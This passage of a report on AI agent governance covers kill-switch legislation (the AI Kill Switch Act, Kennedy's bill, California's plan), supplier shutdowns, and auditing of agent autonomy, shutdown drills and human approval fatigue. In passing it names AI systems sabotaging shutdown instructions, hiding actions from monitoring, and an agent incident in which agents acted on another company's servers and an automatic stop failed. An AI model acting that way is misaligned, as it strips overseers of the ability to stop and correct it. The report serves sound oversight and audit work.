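| Singapore's financial guidelines (2025 draft) | Guidance | Board and senior management | Controls rise with the risk rating | No named holder |
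| US bank model guidance (2026) | Guidance | Doesn't cover agents | Doesn't cover agents | Doesn't cover agents |
| CISA and partners | Guidance | Designers choose the approval points | A person approves high-impact actions | Containment and reversal, no named holder |
| NIST framework | Voluntary | Executive leadership | No level set | Company assigns responsibility for deactivation |

Where the rules give boards a role, boards approve a framework or a risk appetite. This matches the division of work that suits most companies, in which the board sets a yearly loss limit and management applies it. The board's veto over a Level 4 refund agent is therefore the company's own choice. The compliance team shouldn't present it to directors as a legal duty, because directors who discover otherwise may drop a useful control.

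Lawmakers have good reasons not to name an approver. A bank with 50,000 employees and a shop with six can't use the same committee, and if the law required a board vote, many boards would vote with little deliberation. But a company can satisfy much of the guidance with a paragraph about "appropriate oversight" and still have nobody who is allowed to stop the agent outside working hours. Article 26 is the most useful corrective because it requires the people who oversee a system to have the authority to do so. Companies outside its scope could adopt that requirement now.

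### The AI Kill Switch Act

Developers face a separate set of proposals. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), a press release from the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, points out that no American rule requires the developers of powerful models to keep a working way to intervene. To change that, Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 (U.S. Congress, 2026). It hasn't become law, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

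The bill covers a company that meets three conditions. It must operate an AI system developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power at cloud prices, or a product that contains such a system. It must offer the technology to others through a hosted service, a programming interface or something similar. It and its affiliates must together have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. The Secretary of Homeland Security would update these definitions every year.

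The largest model developers would qualify. A software company that sells agents built on somebody else's model might also qualify if its sales are high enough. The retailer almost certainly wouldn't, because it earns its money from selling kettles and laptops. A developer that only publishes its model for others to download may not qualify either, unless the Secretary widens the definition. Such a developer also couldn't shut down the copies that other people run.

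A covered company would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, end users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. It would also have to report an incident within 15 days of learning of it. Under the text from 13 July, the Secretary must consider milder steps when writing the rules, including slowing a system down, disabling one capability, or moving users to an earlier version. Lieu's office, however, describes the ability to slow a system down as a requirement for companies. The Secretary must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

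The Secretary, acting through the director of CISA, would have the power to order a shutdown after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary would first have to determine that a covered incident had occurred. Covered incidents include unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of damage. They also include events that may come before any harm, such as a system sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its actions from monitoring or pursuing a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended.

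The response has to be proportionate. After an order, the company must preserve the model and its records, notify users as far as practicable and confirm that it has complied. The government then checks that it has. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the shutdown continues in the meantime. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order.

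The maximum penalty is $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for disobeying the emergency provisions.

Two exceptions weaken the bill. The first excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The sponsors cite the Hugging Face breach as a reason for the bill, but OpenAI's agents were taking a test at the time. Tom's Hardware, in *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*, concludes that an identical event wouldn't appear to trigger the emergency power. A government lawyer could reply that testing is no longer structured once agents run code on another company's servers. That argument is helped by the bill's definition of red-teaming, which specifies a controlled environment, but the bill doesn't define "other structured testing". Congress could remove the doubt by limiting the exception to conduct that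 stays inside the test.

The second exception covers technical defects that a company corrects within 30 days of discovering them. This is reasonable for a late form, but much less so for a defect in the switch itself. A developer whose automatic stop failed during an incident, as OpenAI's did in September, might avoid any penalty by repairing it within that time. The bill also doesn't require regular tests of the switch, though the Secretary could presumably add them in the rules.

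The bill also requires companies to be able to shut a system down, but it doesn't require them to give anyone the authority to do so. In September, OpenAI's staff had the capability to end the training run by hand, and it took them two and a half hours. A federal order would have been no faster, since the Secretary would have had to learn of the incident, consult two other officials and make a formal determination. The power to issue such an order is better suited to cases where a company knows about a danger and refuses to act.

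### Senator Kennedy's bill and California's plan

Republican Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would leave the shutdown decision with the companies. It would require them to build an emergency off-switch for superintelligent models, according to the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD Senatosunda "yapay zeka acil kapatma tuşu" yasa tasarısının oylanması talebi engellendi*. Stan notes that, unlike Lieu's bill, it wouldn't give the switch to the government.

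In September 2026, Kennedy asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Rand Paul objected, arguing that Congress could kill innovation by acting before it understood the technology. The headline of the Washington Examiner's *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul* (2026) slightly overstates the result, because an objection ends only the shortcut and the Senate could still take up the bill in the normal way. McEachran reports that Tom Kean Jr introduced a House bill with the same name as Kennedy's on 24 September.

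Kennedy's approach avoids the danger that an official who knows little about a system, or has a political grudge against its owner, could shut it down when hospitals and banks depend on it. But it leaves the decision with people who would lose revenue by shutting the system down.

California would combine the two approaches. On 18 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order telling state officials to gather experts and produce recommendations within two months, including on a switch for frontier models that an independent organisation would keep verifying (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight*, 2026). The order doesn't require anyone to build a kill switch, although many headlines linked it to one. *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California,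 2026) names four advisers, including Gillian Hadfield and Rob Reich, who both study how to govern AI.

*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes recommendations, released on 18 November, that would require companies to develop verified protocols for shutting down their models and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Johnson (2026), in *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases*, reports that the state's power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. Developers of large systems would have to show beforehand that they can shut those systems down, and the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents would fall from 15 days to 48 hours.

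This design is better than either federal bill in two respects. It calls for proof that the switch works before anyone needs it, and it lets the company act first, with the state as a backstop. It is also the least developed of the three, since the state legislature doesn't return until 7 December and nobody has yet drafted the recommendations as legislation. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with legislators on "real shutdown authority".

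For now, California's binding rules on frontier developers come mainly from its Transparency in Frontier AI Act. The act took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires large developers to adopt safety frameworks, according to *Executive Order N-5-26*, a summary of a separate order by the law firm Akin Gump. Developers have also made voluntary promises, including under a White House accord in September. None of these rules or promises gives a deployer a say in when its supplier switches off a model.

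### When the supplier's model goes dark

The US government has already caused an interruption in access to AI models without a kill-switch law. On 12 June 2026, the Department of Commerce imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Lieu's office says the department used an export law to shut the systems down. According to a more precise account in Tom's Hardware, Anthropic suspended access for every customer because it couldn't verify users' nationality in real time. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

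An American company with only American staff could therefore have lost its agent because of a rule about foreigners. An order can affect far more deployers than its wording covers if the supplier has no narrower way to comply. Lieu's bill might reduce this problem by requiring suppliers to be able to suspend individual accounts and patterns of use. But a retailer whose agent happened to match a suspicious pattern might then lose access while everyone else kept it.

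TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the bill raises concerns about business continuity. The bill gives suppliers' customers little protection. Suppliers would have to notify them as soon as practicable after a shutdown order, so the retailer might see refunds pile up before it is told why. Only the supplier could ask the Secretary to reconsider. If the supplier took the full 48 hours to ask and the Secretary took five days to answer, the refund desk would have 14,000 refunds waiting, even if the supplier won.

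An interruption from 12 June to 1 July lasts about 19 days. At 2,000 refunds a day, the desk would face 38,000 refunds and about 1,270 hours of work, enough for more than eight people working full days, every day. The desk couldn't simply wait, because in the EU an online shop must generally repay customers within 14 days of learning that they have cancelled a purchase, although it can hold the money until the goods come back or the customer proves they've been sent. A fallback that the company has tested for one day a month may not last for three weeks.

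The company can use a second model as a backup, but it would do better to qualify that model in advance. If it connects the model only on the day of the shutdown, the agent has to start again at Level 1, which saves little work. If it instead sends 5% of ordinary refunds to the second model beforehand, it gains 100 reviewed cases a day, reaching 500 in five days and 3,000 in a month. The review board can then approve the model for Level 3 before anyone needs it.

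The second model should come from a different supplier, since Anthropic had to suspend two models at once. Buyers of a ready-made agent also need to ask which model it uses, because two vendors may depend on the same developer. The extra cost is probably worth it for a bank that screens card payments, but may not be for a refund desk that can borrow eight employees and apologise for a delay. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act already requires banks and insurers to plan their exit from technology services that support critical or important functions.

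A company can also run a downloadable model on its own servers. An order to the developer wouldn't switch off that copy, although a government might find other ways to restrict its use. Only the company could then stop the model, so its own kill switch would matter more. It would also have to pay for the hardware and the staff to maintain it.

A supplier may also keep the service going by moving customers to an earlier version of the model, one of the milder steps in Lieu's bill. The refund agent would then be running on a model that nobody at the company had approved for Level 3, perhaps without anyone there noticing. The company should record the model version with every refund, and its payment system should hold payments for an employee's approval whenever the version isn't on the approved list. The contract should require the supplier to notify the duty officer of any shutdown or substitution,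 because the duty officer can be reached when the purchasing department is closed.

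## How are these assignments audited?

An auditor has to establish whether an assignment of authority is well designed and whether people followed it. A company can pass one check and fail the other. For example, its table may have one Accountable role in every row, but an engineer may have raised the agent's limits without asking anyone. Or staff may follow every rule in the table, but the rules may leave nobody able to stop the agent on a Sunday. It makes sense to check the design first, since following a bad rule doesn't protect anyone.

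The auditor can do much of the design check from documents alone, looking for table rows with no Accountable role or more than one, people who approve their own requests, and roles that nobody currently holds. FSI-AgentGov's table for financial firms would fail this check because half its rows don't have exactly one Accountable role. The auditor also compares the company's list of agents with the logins its systems have issued to agents. If 19 agents have logins but only 14 are on the list, the other five have no authorised autonomy level.

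### An audit of the refund agent

Suppose the company's register lists the refund agent at Level 3, with a cap of $50 per refund. The auditor asks an engineer to export the permissions of the agent's login to the payment system. If the login can pay up to $500, the assignment fails the audit, even if the agent has never paid more than $50, because only the agent's instructions keep it under the cap. The auditor should also request a $51 refund in a test account, since settings don't always work as labeled. The auditor also has to check everything else the login can reach. For example, a permission to issue store credit, left over from an old trial, would let the agent spend money in a way nobody approved.

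Next, the auditor traces the promotion to Level 3 back to a named approver, a date and the evidence, and checks that the approval came before the change in permissions. If engineers widened the agent's permissions on 3 March and the chair of the review board signed on 10 March, the agent handled about 14,000 refunds without authority, and the later signature doesn't change that. The auditor also needs the exact version of the request that the chair saw, because a team can add test results to a shared file after the decision. The auditor should also recount at least one figure. If the team reported 500 reviewed refunds with no errors, the refund desk's own records should contain those 500 reviews.

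A signature can be genuine even if the signer had no authority to give it. The auditor checks who was chair that day, whether a deputy who signed had a written delegation, and whether the board should have signed instead. Suppose the team assumed 2,000 refunds a day and put the worst plausible loss at $200,000, within management's limit of $250,000. If the desk was already handling 3,000 a day, the correct figure was $300,000 and the promotion needed the board's approval.

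The shutdown drill should come without warning. The auditor agrees the plan with one or two senior people, so that nobody mistakes the drill for an attack, then raises an alert about a dummy agent at 2 a.m. on a Sunday. The duty officer should get the same call as in a real incident. The auditor records when the alert went out, when somebody acknowledged it, when somebody decided to stop the agent, and when its last payment went through. The auditor should examine the time between acknowledgement and decision as closely as the speed of the switch, since OpenAI's September run continued long after somebody had acknowledged the alert. After the drill, the auditor asks for a list of the dummy customers who had already received money. If nobody can produce one, the manual fallback probably doesn't work, even though the switch does.

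The last test checks whether the agent can alter its own logs or autonomy level. An engineer signs in with the agent's credentials and tries to delete a log entry, raise the cap and change the level in the register. Each attempt should fail and leave a record. A log can be incomplete even without tampering, so the auditor compares it with a record the agent can't edit, such as the bank statement. If the log shows 60,000 refunds for the month and the bank statement shows 60,012, someone has to explain why 12 are missing from the log.

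### What a sample of promotions can show

A large company may promote agents hundreds of times a year, so the auditor will usually check only a sample of the files. If 25 randomly chosen promotions all have proper approval, the failure rate across all promotions could still be as high as about 11%, at 95% confidence. With 60, the limit falls to about 5%. Finding even one promotion without proper approval raises these limits considerably.

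| Promotions checked | Upper bound with no exceptions | Upper bound with one exception |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11% | 18% |
| 60 | 5% | 8% |
| 100 | 3% | 5% |

If an auditor checks 25 of a company's 400 promotions in a year and finds no problems, more than 40 of the 400 could still be improper. An auditor who reports "no exceptions" should also report how many improper promotions the sample could have missed, because directors may otherwise assume there were none. A company with only 30 promotions a year has no reason to sample and can have every file checked.

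Random samples are also poor at finding failures that cluster. Suppose the chair was on holiday throughout August and a deputy signed without a delegation. A sample of 25 from the whole year would include about two promotions from August on average, and might include none. The auditor should add files from periods when people tend to skip steps, such as holidays and the weeks before a big sale.

To find promotions that nobody approved, the auditor has to start from the payment system's record of changed permissions and look for the approval behind each change. A sample drawn from the review board's minutes would include only promotions that went to the board. Starting from the permissions record is also the only way to catch increases in autonomy that come from a new tool or a vendor's changed default.

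Some exceptions are more serious than others. A missing date on a Level 1 form is a clerical fault, but if an agent can pay refunds on its own and nobody approved that authority, the company should lower the agent's autonomy level that day, whatever the failure rate in the rest of the sample.

### Did the approver look at anything?

An approval can be genuine and timely but still worthless if it is given by reflex. This applies both to the clerk who clicks through refunds at Level 1 and to the chair who signs a promotion. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that approval by reflex can go unnoticed long before any failure gets through. An auditor who waits for an incident will therefore find the problem late.

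The best measurements of the problem come from software. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents for public projects, covering 11,429 reviews over about seven months. The reviewers approved 27.9% of the agents' submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. Over the same period, they went from requesting changes in 11.2% of reviews to 5.6%, and wrote 22% fewer comments per review.

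The agents may instead have improved, in which case approving more of their work was reasonable. Yu and colleagues can't rule this out, because they had no direct measure of the code's quality. They did find that the size of the submissions hardly changed, and that approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything. The reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut back most on comments. That fits habit better than well-founded trust, though someone who trusts an agent for good reason might also comment less. However, 28% of the reviewers became stricter.

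A longer wait for review can be mistaken for greater care. In the study, the median wait between a submission and its review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, probably because submissions sat in a longer queue. At the refund desk, the auditor should measure the time from when a clerk opens a case to when they click "approve". If a clerk approved 900 refunds in an eight-hour shift, they spent at most 32 seconds on each on average, instead of the two minutes the company had planned.

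Interpreting rejection rates requires a similar calculation. A clerk who spends two minutes on each refund reviews 240 a day. If 0.5% of the agent's proposals are wrong, even a perfect clerk will have nothing to reject on about 30% of days. But a clerk who catches every error would go a whole week, or 1,200 refunds, without a rejection only about once in 400 weeks. Yu and colleagues suggest sending long runs of approvals for a second inspection, and this calculation gives a rough idea of how long a run should be to trigger one.

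High approval rates aren't always a bad sign. Anthropic's experienced users also interrupted their agents more. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes from this that oversight changes form with experience. The auditor should therefore count interruptions too, because approving everything is still a bad sign in a clerk who never interrupts.

The most direct test is to plant errors, as a company can do before a promotion. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of AI ratings of teaching videos, experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of the largest errors but only 29% of the smallest. Refund clerks with the same overall rates would stop about four of 10 wrong refunds on a day with 2,000 refunds, and would hold up about 200 good ones. The score has to include false alarms, because a clerk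 who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

Planting errors also gives only an estimate of how many errors clerks catch. If they catch 40 of 50, their true catch rate could be between about 66% and 90%. That is precise enough to judge the desk as a whole, but if one clerk sees only five of the planted refunds and misses two, that is too little evidence for a bad review.

In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), a person working with a team of AI agents detected 12% of the agents' errors in each of the first two experiments and 26% in the third. These figures are lower than the catch rate for planted errors partly because the agents corrected many of their own mistakes first. The person still helped by noticing results that made no physical sense. Because catch rates vary so widely, the refund desk has to measure its own.

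Interviews are a poor substitute for direct evidence of how carefully staff review an AI system's work. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced defects without any visible sign of failure. Participants were often highly confident even when they missed these defects, and many had run only generic checks. A clerk who tells an auditor "I read every one carefully" may likewise believe it and still have missed errors.

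A better interface may not fix this either. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new interface that showed what the task required and what the agent had assumed. People found errors faster and felt more confident in their decisions, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve. If the company buys a new approval dashboard, the auditor should repeat the planted-error test before accepting that oversight has improved.

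The auditor should still look at what the approval screen displays. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents causing problems with people's files. User review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched to automatic approval, and in 31 the request gave too little information to judge. A clerk who sees only "Approve action 4471?" can't scrutinise the action, so whoever designed the screen is at fault.

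These measures work less well for the people who approve promotions. The chair of the review board may decide only 30 requests a year, too few for a meaningful rejection rate. The auditor can instead look at the questions the chair asked and the requests the chair sent back for more work. With the chief executive's consent, the auditor could also submit a flawed request, such as one that reports 500 clean cases in the summary but lists only 50 in the appendix. The auditor would block this request from taking effect even if the chair approved it.

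When reviewers do badly, a company should improve their training and work schedules before warning them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that long use of AI systems erodes the skills that oversight needs. It recommends rotating people, training them to recognise fatigue, and preserving their knowledge of the work. At the refund desk, clerks could alternate between reviewing the agent's proposals and deciding cases themselves, which would also keep them practised at the manual fallback.

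### Who does the audit?

Internal audit, the third line, can do most of these tests. Its staff know the company's systems and can run a drill at short notice. They should report to the board's audit committee rather than to the CTO, and shouldn't have helped write the RACI table. Many auditors will need an engineer's help with the permission checks, and that engineer shouldn't have set the permissions.

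Outside certification usually covers more of the company in less detail. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and processes with which an organisation controls its AI. According to IEC (2025), organisations that use AI can be certified, as well as those that develop it, so the retailer could apply. The standard requires the organisation to define responsibilities and audit itself, but it doesn't set autonomy levels or specify who approves them, so a certified retailer's refund agent could still have a login that allows refunds of up to $500.

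In July 2025, ISO/IEC 42006 added requirements for the certifying bodies. These supplement the general rules for certifying management systems, because auditors of AI need specialised knowledge (ISO, 2025). BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) says the standard sets specific competence criteria for certifiers' staff because this certification market is new. A buyer who sees an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate should ask whether its issuer meets ISO/IEC 42006 and which parts of the business the certificate covers.

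Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports that the American accountants' institute AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched a joint certification in October. It combines SOC 2, an established examination of a company's security controls, with technical tests of AI agents that assessors repeat every quarter. Quarterly tests suit agents better than yearly ones because a vendor may change the model several times a year.

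The CSA has proposed three tiers of certification. A buyer would need to know who did the checking at each tier. In the CSA's existing registry for cloud services, suppliers assess themselves at the lowest level and the next level requires an outside audit, but many customers may not know the difference.

Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates issued by an outside body, which might be a government institute, a charity or a company. A developer would give this body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", a structured argument with evidence that the agent behaves at a particular level of autonomy and no higher. The body would run its own private tests before issuing the certificate.

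Feng and colleagues also sketch a way to find an agent's autonomy level. Evaluators first run the agent on a set of tasks without help. If it reaches the pass mark, it counts as level five, where the user only observes. If it doesn't, a standby user helps, at first only by approving or rejecting actions and later by giving advice, until the agent passes. The least help it needs to pass determines its level. This can take five rounds, though evaluators can save time by starting at the level they expect.

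This test fits awkwardly with the rest of the proposal. Taken literally, it measures how much help an agent needs, whereas Feng and colleagues hold that autonomy is a design choice separate from capability. A refund agent that could pass without help would count as level five even if the payment system held every refund for a clerk's approval. An audit would do better to test whether the agent can get past the points where it is supposed to stop. Feng and colleagues also point out that an agent that needs one simple approval may be about as risky as one that needs none. A certificate would therefore reveal little about safety unless someone had also measured how carefully the customer's staff review what they approve.

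### The White House Accord

The largest developers have promised to bring in external auditors. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, has four layers of oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company should have internal controls that monitor its models, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure problems get fixed. This resembles banks' three lines of defense, with an outside check added.

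*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the commitments of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The commitment on board review is weaker, because each company "will aim to" have its board committee meet by the end of January to review compliance, in the White House's words, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

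The pledges are voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could sign a contract on 31 December, meet its commitment and receive the first report a year later. Oddly, the auditors also arrive a month before the standards they would check. That could be an advantage if they comment on the drafts, but an auditor who helps write a standard is less independent when judging whether it works.

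The four layers don't determine who may give a model more freedom or stop it. An auditor could still raise the question, because one aim is to keep models from accessing systems in unintended ways, and the people on call are part of that control. A thorough auditor at OpenAI would ask who now has to end a training run after an alert, and then test that arrangement at night.

### Paperwork and pay

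Critics say audits reward companies for producing documents. Knight Capital gives good reason to worry about this, because the reviews behind its yearly certificate missed the risk that mattered most. A company that expects an audit may write more policies without holding more drills, particularly if the auditor finds policies easier to check.

Documents are still useful. Without a dated approval, nobody can establish whether a promotion was authorized, and people who know they will have to sign may read more carefully. But the objection is a strong argument for auditors to spend their time differently. The $51 refund, the attempt to edit the log, the planted errors and the Sunday drill all test what happens in practice, and a company can't pass them with paperwork alone. An auditor with only a week should run these tests before reading the policy manual.

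People can game even practical tests. If clerks learn that auditors look for low rejection rates, some will reject a few valid refunds a day to appear careful. If drills always fall in the first week of the quarter, the duty officer will be more alert that week. The auditor can vary the dates and count false alarms, but any measure that affects people's pay will lose some of its value.

The other objection is that companies choose and pay their own auditors, who may go easy on a client they want to keep. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) applies this objection to the Accord, which doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. An auditor might assess controls it had helped design, or agree to a scope that leaves out the main risks.

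Desai proposes minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of their commercial ties, published methods and independent reviews of their work. She runs a firm that sells accredited AI audits, so stricter entry rules could bring it business. The proposals are still sound, and accredited certifiers already work under some of them. The general rules that ISO/IEC 42006 builds on forbid a certifier from advising a client on the management system it certifies. Neither Desai's proposals nor these existing rules change who pays the assessors.

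Experimental evidence suggests that how auditors are paid affects what they report. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a trial in which some factories were randomly assigned an auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that others might repeat the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the legal limit, and the factories cut their pollution. The trial changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the payment alone. Pollution is also easier to measure again than a company's decisions about its agents.

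For AI developers, the closest equivalent would be a shared fund from which a public body assigns and pays the auditors. The Accord has nothing like it. Anthropic's arrangement is a partial step, since the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the outside reviewers the company selects. A retailer could have its board's audit committee choose the auditor and set the fee for three years in advance, so that the CTO can't threaten to take the work elsewhere after a bad report. It could also pay a second firm to spend a day each year repeating a few of the tests, starting with the $51 refund.
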